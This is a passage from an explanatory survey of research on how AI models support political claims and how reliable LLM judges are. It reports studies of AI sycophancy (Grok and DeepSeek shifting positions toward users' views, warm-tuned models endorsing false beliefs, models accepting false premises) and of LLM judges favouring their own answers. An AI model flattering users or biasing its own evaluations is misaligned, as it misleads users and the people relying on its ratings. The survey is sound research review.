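A model's rating is of little use if it changes when the model is asked again. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models as judges of six kinds of material, including political answers, which the models rated for hedging and refusal. The researchers repeated each request, added a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or reversed the order of two arguments. Averaged over these tests, the models changed their verdicts 2% to 9% of the time.

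The models were much less stable when challenged. They changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted objections, and 62% to 91% when another model argued against them. Where the researchers knew the right answer, most of these changes were for the worse. But the lower range, for unchallenged verdicts, is the relevant one for the EMI score, because each model rates a passage once and nobody disputes the rating.

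That range could be too high or too low for the EMI raters. The Meta researchers chose borderline cases, which should make verdicts less stable than on ordinary texts. But when the judges used a five-point scale, the researchers counted only changes of at least two points, so they would not have counted a shift from 2 to 3, which would change an EMI score. The nine judges were also much more capable than the small models in the parliamentary study.

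Disagreement among the nine judges before anyone challenged them best predicted an unstable verdict. Disagreement among the three EMI raters might therefore help identify doubtful passages, but averaging their ratings hides it.

If a model consistently rated certain wording higher or lower, its scores would be biased even when averaged over thousands of answers. Hedging is an obvious candidate. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two answers to each of 100 job-interview questions, with the same content but with phrases like "I think" and "it seems" in only one of them. All seven models they tested rated the hedged answers lower, at an average of 2.61 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the confident ones. That is about 20% lower. The paper reports 25.6%, which appears to be the gap as a share of the lower rating.

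Yin and colleagues found much less of a problem when questions had a right answer. In another test, the three models chose correctly in 92% to 99% of cases even though the incorrect answers were assertive and the correct ones were hedged. This may be because a model can judge a factual answer by whether it is correct, but has less information besides tone when rating an interview. Rating the style of a political answer seems closer to rating an interview. Neither experiment had models rate how much evidence an answer used, so it remains untested whether the EMI raters would treat "studies suggest" as weaker evidence than "studies show".

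### Whether models favor their own style

Language models that rate text by other language models may prefer text that resembles their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

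This comparison holds the answer fixed, so differences in answer quality alone cannot explain the gap. Showing the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the gap, which suggests that they respond to something in the text. Ansari and colleagues propose that this could be a shared style or preferred kinds of evidence. A preference for certain kinds of evidence would be a serious problem for an EMI score, because the raters would be scoring the same thing they have a preference about.

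Clear criteria do not remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether texts met yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When a text failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The three EMI raters also come from different families, so averaging their ratings should also reduce the bias. In medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, the bias was stronger for criteria that described a fault. The evidence-free rating resembles such a criterion, so a model might be especially likely to miss appeals to feeling in its own writing.

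Part of the apparent bias may arise because a model that chooses its own wrong answer cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's own poor answer with an equally poor one from another model. The judges often chose that answer too, which accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in the paper's replications of four earlier studies.

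The models that Roytburg and colleagues tested included two of the EMI raters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of open-ended instructions, Llama's average probability of voting for its own answer when that answer was the worse one was 39.1%, and Qwen's was 37.6%. After the researchers subtracted the probability of voting for similarly poor answers by other models, 6.8 and 4.9 percentage points remained. On questions testing truthfulness, the remainder was larger, at 9.1 and 11.7 points.

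Judges' bias toward their own model family can also be small or reversed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges preferred feedback from their own model family with how often other judges preferred it. The difference was 3.8 percentage points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but −2.8 for Qwen, which preferred its own family's feedback less often than the other judges did.

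In all of these experiments, the models judged quality or correctness. The EMI raters judge style, and no published study appears to have tested whether they rate text like their own as more evidence-based. The risk is most direct for assistants built on Llama, Qwen or Apertus, since one of the three raters would be a closely related model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not closely related to any of the raters, but their scores could still be inflated if language models prefer machine-written text in general. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which model judges favored AI-written medical answers over human ones, apparently because of their length and wording. If the EMI raters share this preference, comparisons with members of Congress would make the assistants seem more evidence-based than they are. Averaging the three ratings would not correct this, because all three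 raters are language models.

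## How assistants support what they say about politics

Developers publish rules for how their assistants should handle political questions and test whether the assistants follow them. The rules cover evidence, personal opinions and emotional language, but the tests mainly measure balance. Information about how assistants support their claims therefore has to come from outside researchers, who have used several methods other than the EMI score.

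### What the rules ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in a document called the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) treats factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, the assistant should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so the assistant should clearly say that slavery is wrong. OpenAI has since changed the document, adding principles for teenage users in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

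The minimum wage raises both kinds of question. Whether an increase reduces employment is a factual question, even if economists disagree about the answer, while how much full-time workers deserve to earn is a moral one. Under these rules, ChatGPT should answer the first with research and the second by describing competing values.

The rules also restrict emotional and slanted language. On sensitive topics, the assistant should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a source. It must not use psychological manipulation or selective emphasis to pursue its own agenda. Neutrality is the default, but a user can ask for a one-sided argument, and a company that builds a product on the model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action.

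OpenAI's own sample answers contain less evidence than the rules might suggest. The approved answer to a question about raising taxes on the wealthy explains that higher taxes could pay for public services, but could also discourage investment or drive capital abroad. It gives no figures, studies or sources that a reader could check, though its causal reasoning counts as evidence-based under the criteria of the 2026 parliamentary study. An approved answer about affirmative action begins, "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic." The word "believe" would count toward intuition on the older word lists, although the assistant is avoiding an opinion.

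Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, puts more weight on equal treatment. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth, engagement and analytical rigor. During training, the company rewards answers that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. It also adds instructions on political neutrality to the system prompt, a text that accompanies every conversation on Claude.ai.

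According to Fortune (2025), these instructions tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terminology. Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view so well that the people who hold it would accept the description. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic does not want Claude to make political claims without proof, which is the closest thing to a rule about evidence.

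An executive order of July 2025 required AI models that US federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking". This requirement concerns whether claims are true rather than how an assistant supports them, since an assistant can state a correct unemployment figure without offering any support for it.

### What developers test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

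The model GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Two of these faults overlap with intuition-based language. A model that presents opinions as its own supports its claims with belief, and one that amplifies a user's slant often does so in emotional terms. These two faults and one-sided coverage were the three most common in OpenAI's results, and they appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions. Even so, the scores were low, with worst-case values of 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

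The five faults in OpenAI's test do not include a lack of evidence. An assistant could write that supporters of a higher minimum wage consider it basic fairness, while opponents consider it common sense that higher wages eliminate jobs. This answer contains no data, but it should do well on the test because it is balanced, neutral in tone and free of personal opinion. OpenAI also excluded answers that use web search, which is how an assistant finds current sources to cite.

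OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

Anthropic's test compares answers to pairs of questions that lean in opposite political directions. A model scores poorly if it defends one position at length but gives the other a single sentence. In November 2025, Fortune reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

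These scores depend partly on which model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a rerun on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

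This test, like OpenAI's, does not measure evidence. An assistant could argue for a higher minimum wage with a cashier's story and against it with a shopkeeper's, and the pair would count as balanced if it told both equally well.

### Which techniques assistants use

No published study appears to have scored assistants' answers for EMI, fact-speaking or belief-speaking. The best substitute is *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), an audit of how often five models used persuasive techniques in everyday conversations when nobody had asked them to persuade.

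The researchers took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One political question was whether Jared Kushner abandoned a national COVID-19 testing plan for political advantage.

A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as asking for facts, venting or arguing, while the model under test wrote the assistant's replies. The model under test had instructions to be persuasive in half of the conversations, and in the other half only to write the next reply an AI would make. The 40 questions, 15 user styles, five models and two sets of instructions made 6,000 conversations in total.

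Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five audited models, also labeled the persuasive techniques, with up to three labels per reply from a list of 40. Of the 7,657 replies in the main results, all but three received at least one label. The list includes encouragement, compliments and step-by-step explanations, so a label is not in itself cause for alarm. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without persuading anyone.

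The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of replies. Framing, or presenting information in a particular light, was next at 34.3%. For comparison, the labeling model found logical appeals in 22.6% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

The following table shows how much more or less often the assistants used some of the techniques. The last column matches each technique with the closest style of support, and is not from the study.

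| Technique | Assistants minus Reddit users (percentage points) | Closest style |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | +46.3 | Evidence-based |
| Framing | +29.4 | Neither |
| Reflective thinking | +18.6 | Neither |
| Evidence-based persuasion | +11.2 | Evidence-based |
| Encouragement | +9.1 | Neither |
| Non-expert testimonial | −7.8 | Intuition-based |
| Negative emotion appeal | −10.3 | Intuition-based |

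In a fairly consistent pattern, assistants more often used the techniques that resemble evidence-based language, while people more often used personal stories and negative emotions. But several common techniques fit neither style. For example, asking users what they want from a decision counts as reflective thinking, but it doesn't support a claim.

Logical appeals also differ from evidence. In the labeling model's instructions, an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings is a logical appeal, while the number of Americans who die from smoking each day is evidence-based persuasion. Evidence-based persuasion ranked below encouragement, which appeared in 19.6% of replies. Probably fewer than one reply in five therefore received the evidence label, although the limit of three labels may have hidden some cases. Assistants in this audit mostly reasoned and explained, and cited data much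 less often.

### Politics compared with other topics

Logical appeals appeared in 75.9% of replies about politics, close to the figures for marketing (78.0%) and simple explanations (82.0%). By contrast, 53.1% of replies about mental health included encouragement, and emotional appeals were more common there. The assistants therefore seem to have treated political questions much like requests for an explanation.

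The 75.9% for politics is not directly comparable with the 22.6% for people, because the human figure covers all four forums. More than a third of the human comments also contained none of the techniques, perhaps because a popular comment can be a joke or a single line. Among comments with at least one technique, the share with a logical appeal rises to about 36%. The assistants' figure is still nearly twice as high.

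The five models differed in the persuasion techniques they used. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 percentage points more often than the five-model average, and evidence-based persuasion 8.0 points more often. Alibaba's Qwen3 used more positive emotion (by 11.1 points), affirmation (7.3) and appeals to shared values (3.4) than average, and its mix of techniques was the closest to that of the Reddit users. GPT-5 stood out for its use of framing. Gemini 2.5 Flash used more reciprocity and reflective thinking, and its mix was the least like the Reddit users'.

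These differences are averaged over all four topics, so Qwen3's warmth may come largely from the conversations about mental health. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their training data and tuning. This is plausible, but the audit did not vary training, and models from different companies differ in many other ways.

The simulated users' behavior made less difference than the topic or the model. Logical appeals remained the most common technique for all 15 styles of user behavior. The largest effects the study mentions are a 16.4-point rise in compliments when users told anecdotes and an 11.8-point rise in evidence-based persuasion when they asked factual questions.

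The instruction to persuade made the assistants use more of the same kinds of argument. Logical appeals rose to 77.4%, and framing rose by 18.4 points. Reflective thinking, in which the assistants ask users to think about their own reasons, dropped from about 21% to 3.7%.

### How far to trust the audit

Only ten of the 40 questions were political, and all ten came from popular posts on a single forum. A question about whether Kushner abandoned a testing plan is easier to answer with facts than one about abortion. If the ten posts had been about moral disagreements, the share of logical appeals might have been lower.

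The conversations also differed from those on a public website. A model wrote the users' messages, and real users may respond differently. The assistants were given a short instruction to write an AI's next message, which might lead a model to imitate a typical AI's way of talking. Claude also presumably lacked the neutrality instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai.

Another problem is that people do not always agree on the labels. Two experts labeled 53 replies, and the researchers measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.847 when every label counted equally, but 0.597 when every technique counted equally, however rare. The experts therefore agreed well on common techniques and less well on rare ones.

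The labeling model was less accurate than these figures suggest. Its precision was 58.3%, so about four in ten of its labels matched neither expert's. The 46-point gap in logical appeals between assistants and people is probably too large for such errors to explain, but gaps of a few points between two models are less reliable.

### What readers notice

Readers' impressions could also substitute for an EMI score, since Aroyehun and colleagues used people's ratings to check the score. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 4,829 participants that compared political messages by language models with messages by people. Readers considered the models' messages more factual and logical, and the human ones more personal.

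These results fit the audit, even though the messages came from GPT-3-era models, now several generations old. But the models in these experiments were writing to persuade, while an assistant usually answers a question.

### What happens when users ask for emotion

Assistants prefer logic by default, but a short instruction can change that. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) studied arguments that twelve models wrote on controversial topics such as the death penalty, abortion, illegal immigration and climate change. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all old now. Every prompt told the model to change someone's mind. Some prompts asked for rational arguments, some asked for emotional ones, and a simpler version did not specify a type.

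The researchers measured the results with LIWC, the word-counting program that Lasser's team had compared with their own scores. They treated words about thinking, causes and certainty as signs of rational persuasion, and words about feelings as signs of emotional persuasion.

The emotional prompts produced the most emotional words, as expected, but surprisingly they also produced the most "rational" words in nearly every category. Causal words were the main exception, since most models used fewer of them in emotional arguments than in at least one other version. Anger was unexpectedly higher in the rational arguments than in the emotional ones.

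Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that emotional prompts can bring out complex rational arguments. A simpler explanation is that the word categories do not measure rational argument very well. A sentence such as "think how that family must feel" contains a word about thinking, but it gives no reason that anyone could check. Anyone who audits assistants by counting words could likewise mistake an answer full of emotional appeals for an unusually well-reasoned one.

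The emotional arguments also contained more words expressing certainty and more tentative words than the rational ones. A single instruction can therefore add both kinds of words to a text, which supports treating confidence separately from style.

The study is less informative about what models do when nobody specifies a style. Texts from the simpler prompt contained the fewest emotional words, which the researchers see as a preference for rational persuasion, but they also contained the fewest words about thinking. The simpler prompt also differed from the others in more than one way, because only the others described the reader's gender and personality.

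Human annotators checked 517 of the rational and emotional arguments for six classic principles of influence. The most common was social proof, the suggestion that many other people already think or act this way, which appeared in 59% of the arguments. Appeals to authority came second, at 45.6%. These were also the two principles the models used most when the prompt asked for rational arguments. An appeal to authority may mention a real study or just mention scientists, so even when the models followed an instruction to be rational, they did not always give readers data to judge for themselves.

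### When the evidence is missing, vague or contradictory

So far we have not considered whether the assistants had any evidence for their claims. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, controlled the available evidence by giving models passages to base their answers on. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about the positions of political parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections.

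The passages came from two popular websites, Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, where parties explain their positions to help voters compare them. After rewriting the passages in a standard form, the researchers created five altered versions of the evidence:

| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| **Absent** | Removed the relevant passage |
| **Vague** | Rewrote it so that the party's position was unclear |
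| **Contradictory** | Added a conflicting passage based on another party's position |
| **Noisy** | Surrounded it with similar but irrelevant passages |
| **Counterfactual** | Replaced it with the position of a party with very different views |

Three smaller models then judged each answer on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it added unsupported claims or expressed doubt, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers used these verdicts to calculate how faithful, impartial and appropriately confident the answers were. They call the overall result the Epistemic Modesty Index, which is also abbreviated EMI but is a different measure from evidence minus intuition.

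On the German questions, Claude scored 91.8%, GPT-5.4 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. The average was 97% with clear evidence, and irrelevant or counterfactual passages made almost no difference. It was lower when the evidence was absent (86%), vague (85%) or contradictory (80%). The Dutch results were higher overall, but the models and conditions ranked in the same order.

When the supplied text lacked the evidence, GPT-5.4 declined to state a position every time. Claude and Qwen usually stated that the information was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. In the German test, 93% of Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position, compared with 79% of Qwen's. Peters and colleagues count all of these answers as failures because the supplied text does not support them. Some users would probably prefer a correct answer with a clear warning, but parties change their positions,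 and answers from memory will not reflect changes made after the model's training.

Vague evidence caused a more serious problem. If a user asks whether a party wants to raise the minimum wage to 15 euros, and the only passage says that the party "stands for fair pay", a careful assistant would reply that the passage does not answer the question. In the study, models pointed out the limits of vague passages only 61% of the time. About a quarter of their answers added unsupported claims, and about a fifth misrepresented the party's position.

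The models had even more difficulty with contradictory passages. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in the first passage without addressing the conflict. Claude mentioned both positions but did not fully describe either. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch test, so it may depend on the parties, the language or the models' prior knowledge.

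An evidence-minus-intuition score would probably miss these failures, because it does not check whether a party's program supports the conclusion an answer draws from it. *Polistemics* can detect them because the researchers knew what each passage said. But it covers only questions about parties' positions, and a model that reports a position correctly may still argue badly about whether the policy would work.

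The study also suggests that assistants tend to soften parties' language when they report it, although the models tested almost never praised or condemned a position. GPT-5.4 softened the most in the German test. The effect varied between parties and was strongest for the far-right AfD. Removing the AfD's name from the passage reduced the softening, so the models seem to have reacted to the party as well as to its words.

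If a party calls low wages a disgrace and an assistant reports that the party "supports higher wages", the assistant leaves out the appeal to feeling. Its answer would probably score as less intuition-based than the party's statement. Leaving out the appeal is reasonable in a neutral summary, but it hides from voters how the party argues.

The evidence for softening is weaker than the evidence for the other failures. The three judging models agreed less about softening than about the other impartiality questions, and no human raters checked their judgments. The researchers also made the language more intense when they standardized the passages, so some answers that seemed to soften a party's rhetoric may have been closer to its original words than the standardized passages were.

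## Whether the user's wording and identity change the answer

People who reply to politicians tend to pick up the politicians' style. In *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies*, Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues (2025) studied 97,510 Twitter replies to 10,164 tweets by members of Congress. They used the word lists from the earlier Twitter study to give each text a fact-minus-belief score, which works much like the EMI score. Fact-speaking tweets drew more fact-speaking replies, and the same held for belief-speaking.

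The effect is small. When a tweet's score was one standard deviation higher, its replies scored 0.075 higher on average. This slope is hard to interpret because the researchers standardized the tweets' scores but not the replies'. Their counts of replies are clearer. Of the replies to the most belief-speaking tweets, 32% were in the most belief-speaking quarter of all replies, compared with 19% of the replies to the most fact-speaking tweets. Both figures would be 25% if a tweet's style made no difference. By a rough calculation, a tweet's style accounts for about 4% of the variation in the style of its replies.

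To check whether people who like data simply prefer to reply to politicians who cite it, Carrella and colleagues looked at 2,105 people who had answered both kinds of tweet from the same politician. These people also used more fact-speaking language when the tweet did.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 394 Americans replied to fictional tweets on ten political issues. Claude had written fact-speaking and belief-speaking versions of each tweet, and each participant saw one randomly chosen version per issue. The replies again followed the style of the tweet, with a slope of 0.182. The effect was probably larger than on Twitter because the researchers had picked the versions with the most extreme scores. Participants also answered a questionnaire on whether they generally trust evidence or intuition, but their answers did not predict the style of their replies.

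The experiment shows that a tweet's wording affects the replies, but not exactly how. Someone who answers a tweet about data is likely to repeat the word "data", which raises the score even if the reply offers no evidence.

### Three ways an assistant could adapt

Suppose a user writes, "I ran a diner for twenty years, and it's just common sense that a higher minimum wage kills jobs. Am I right?" An assistant could adapt to this user in three ways.

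An AI assistant could copy the user's intuition-based style while disagreeing with the user. For example, it might reply that anyone who has waited tables knows that well-paid staff stay longer.

An AI assistant could agree with the user's claim. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when this makes its answers less accurate. One likely cause is that people prefer agreeable answers, so reward models learn to score them higher.

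An assistant could also choose different evidence for different users. It might tell a diner owner about studies that found job losses after minimum wage increases, and tell a union organizer about the border-county studies that found few. Both answers would be evidence-based, and every sentence in them could be accurate, so an EMI score would not reveal the difference.

No published study appears to have tested whether assistants copy a user's evidence-based or intuition-based style. The closest is a persuasion audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, which found that logical appeals dominated for every style of user. This suggests that any copying is limited. The assistants cited more evidence to users who asked factual questions, but they may just have been answering the questions.

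Carrella's team found that people match each other's style in conversation. Base models learn from human conversations, so assistants may copy the user's style to some extent. Later training may instead teach them to explain things calmly whatever the user's tone. Which influence is stronger is an open question.

### What assistants tell users with different views

More is known about whether models agree with users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six models in 7,500 scripted conversations about climate change, abortion, Catalan independence, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

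In most conversations, the user revealed a view on the topic over seven messages, then asked the test question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change, users ranged from strongly skeptical of the science to strongly accepting of it. The scripts were otherwise the same. In some conversations, the user asked the question straight away, which gave each model's default answer.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored that position from 0 to 10. For climate change, 10 stands for the scientific consensus that warming is serious and humans cause it. The table shows the average scores.

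| Model | Strong skeptics | Strong accepters | No stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 9.82 | 9.94 | 9.84 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 9.97 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| **Mistral Small 3.2** | 9.97 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 9.47 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| **Grok 4.3** | 6.78 | 8.35 | 9.64 |

Four of the models gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Google's Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to skeptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to other users. When it did take a position, it too stayed close to the consensus.

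Grok adapted much more. Most of its answers to skeptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. About a quarter sided with the skeptics outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

Grok's tendency to agree with the user does not fully explain its scores. Users who strongly accepted the science also got answers further from the consensus than users who revealed nothing, so something else about the longer conversations probably mattered. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved its score an average of 0.85 points toward the consensus each time.

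Timoneda describes Grok's answers to skeptics as less evidence-based, meaning further from the scientific consensus. An answer can be less evidence-based in this sense and still use evidence-based language, for example by citing temperature data to play down climate change. The audit measured the position each answer took, so it does not show whether Grok supported that position with data or with common sense.

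### Contested topics

The models differed more on abortion, scored from 0 (should always be illegal) to 10 (should always be legal). GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. Its average score was 4.82 for strongly conservative users and 8.40 for strongly liberal ones, compared with a default of 6.79.

The other five models usually declined to take a side. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal even if it describes the arguments on both sides, as OpenAI generally asks its models to do on moral questions. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that a model gave many balanced summaries.

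Refusals can still be uneven across users. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in 3% of those to everyone else. DeepSeek took a position in about a quarter of its answers, and those positions closely tracked the user's politics, with averages ranging from 0.09 for strong conservatives to 8.21 for users at the liberal end.

Some models also leaned toward the user's views before the test question. DeepSeek's replies to the last of the user's opening statements about abortion averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. An audit that scored only the answer to a direct question would miss this.

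All six models leaned toward the user's taste in pizza but condemned Nazism even when the user sympathized with it. Models can evidently adjust to a user's opinion, but how much depends on the topic.

The users never named a party, so the audit mostly shows how models respond to opinions on the topic being discussed. To test whether models also respond to a broader impression of the user, Timoneda had the users in the abortion conversations ask about gun access. Only Grok's answers to the gun question varied with the user's view on abortion.

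These results may soon be out of date. In February 2026, Grok 3's answers on abortion moved toward both liberal and conservative users, but in July, Grok 4.3's moved only toward conservatives. The scores also correlated imperfectly (0.74) with a human coder's, which is good enough to detect Grok's large shift on climate change but leaves more doubt about small differences.

### False claims inside political questions

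Users can also build a false claim into a question, as in "Why did Congress abolish the minimum wage?" A careful assistant would point out that Congress has not abolished it.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested three models on 882 German questions of this type about the positions of political parties. One question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls between EU countries. The AfD actually supported these controls, but Llama replied that there were signs that many voters were angry about the party's opposition.

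Each model answered every question three times, and seven people sorted the answers into three groups:

| Model | Accepted the false claim | Rejected it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 41.4% | 38.1% | 20.5% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 31.3% | 20.7% | 48.1% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 64.1% | 10.4% | 25.5% |

A model that does not know a party's position can hardly correct a mistake about it, so the researchers also asked directly whether each party held each position. Lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem. Even on the positions for which GPT-4o answered all of these direct questions correctly, it rejected the false claim all three times in only 53% of cases.

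Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may imitate people's habit of avoiding open contradiction. In support, they note that GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. The gap could also come from a general tendency to say yes. A question that begins "Is it true that" does not show what the user believes, so a model that wrongly answers yes is not necessarily agreeing with the user.

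The study measured whether models accept a user's claim, not the style of their answers. All three models date from 2024 and two are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The method is still useful because a model can have learned a fact and still fail to use it when a question assumes the opposite.

### Statements that begin "I believe that"

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that the United States had no minimum wage until the 1970s." The claim is false, but the user does believe it. A good assistant should be able to acknowledge the belief without endorsing the claim.

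Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built a set of 13,000 questions to test whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. When a user stated a false belief in the first person, all of the models had trouble acknowledging that the user held it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% on such beliefs, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

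In the 2024 results of *Belief in the Machine*, the models were more accurate on beliefs in the third person (80.7%) than on those in the first person (54.4%).

According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, the models often failed to acknowledge that a person can hold a belief that is factually wrong. A model could fail in this way by insisting on the facts when asked what the user thinks, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* describes the failure as difficulty in telling true beliefs from false ones, which could be misread as meaning that the models accepted the false claims.

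The benchmark matters for political answers because assistants often have to report what voters or parties believe, including false beliefs. It does not measure style copying, agreement or the choice of evidence.

### Warmer assistants and longer histories

An assistant's own style can also affect how often it agrees with users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen.

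The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations with more empathy, informal wording and validating language, while keeping the meaning and factual accuracy the same. They then trained the five models on the rewritten responses.

The warmer models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages.

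The gap widened when users stated a false belief, for instance by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed emotions. Sadness had a particularly strong effect, with a gap of 11.9 points even without a false belief.

Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same responses. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

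The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may have differed in more than warmth. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the errors. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, accuracy also tended to fall, but less consistently.

Some of the errors concern history and politics. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), mentions answers from warm models that cast doubt on the Apollo moon landings and Hitler's fate.

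Warm language is different from intuition-based language, since an assistant can sympathize with a worried shop owner and then support its answer with employment data. The experiment measured errors and agreement with false beliefs, but did not test whether warm models' answers contain less evidence or more appeals to feeling. It showed that training a model to use a different tone can change the factual claims in its answers, even when the training examples are meant to keep the facts the same.

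Information about the user can have a similar effect. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. Without any conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the person in 30% of its answers. Adding a summary of a student's history was associated with an increase of 45 percentage points in that share. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. These questions were personal, so the size of the effect may not carry over to questions about policy.

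### Choosing different reasons

The evidence on whether assistants select different facts for different users is more limited. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, gave ChatGPT information about two invented users through its memory and custom instructions. One opposed abortion and diversity programs, favored gun rights and worried about vaccination, while the other held the opposite views. The researchers did not tell ChatGPT which party either user supported.

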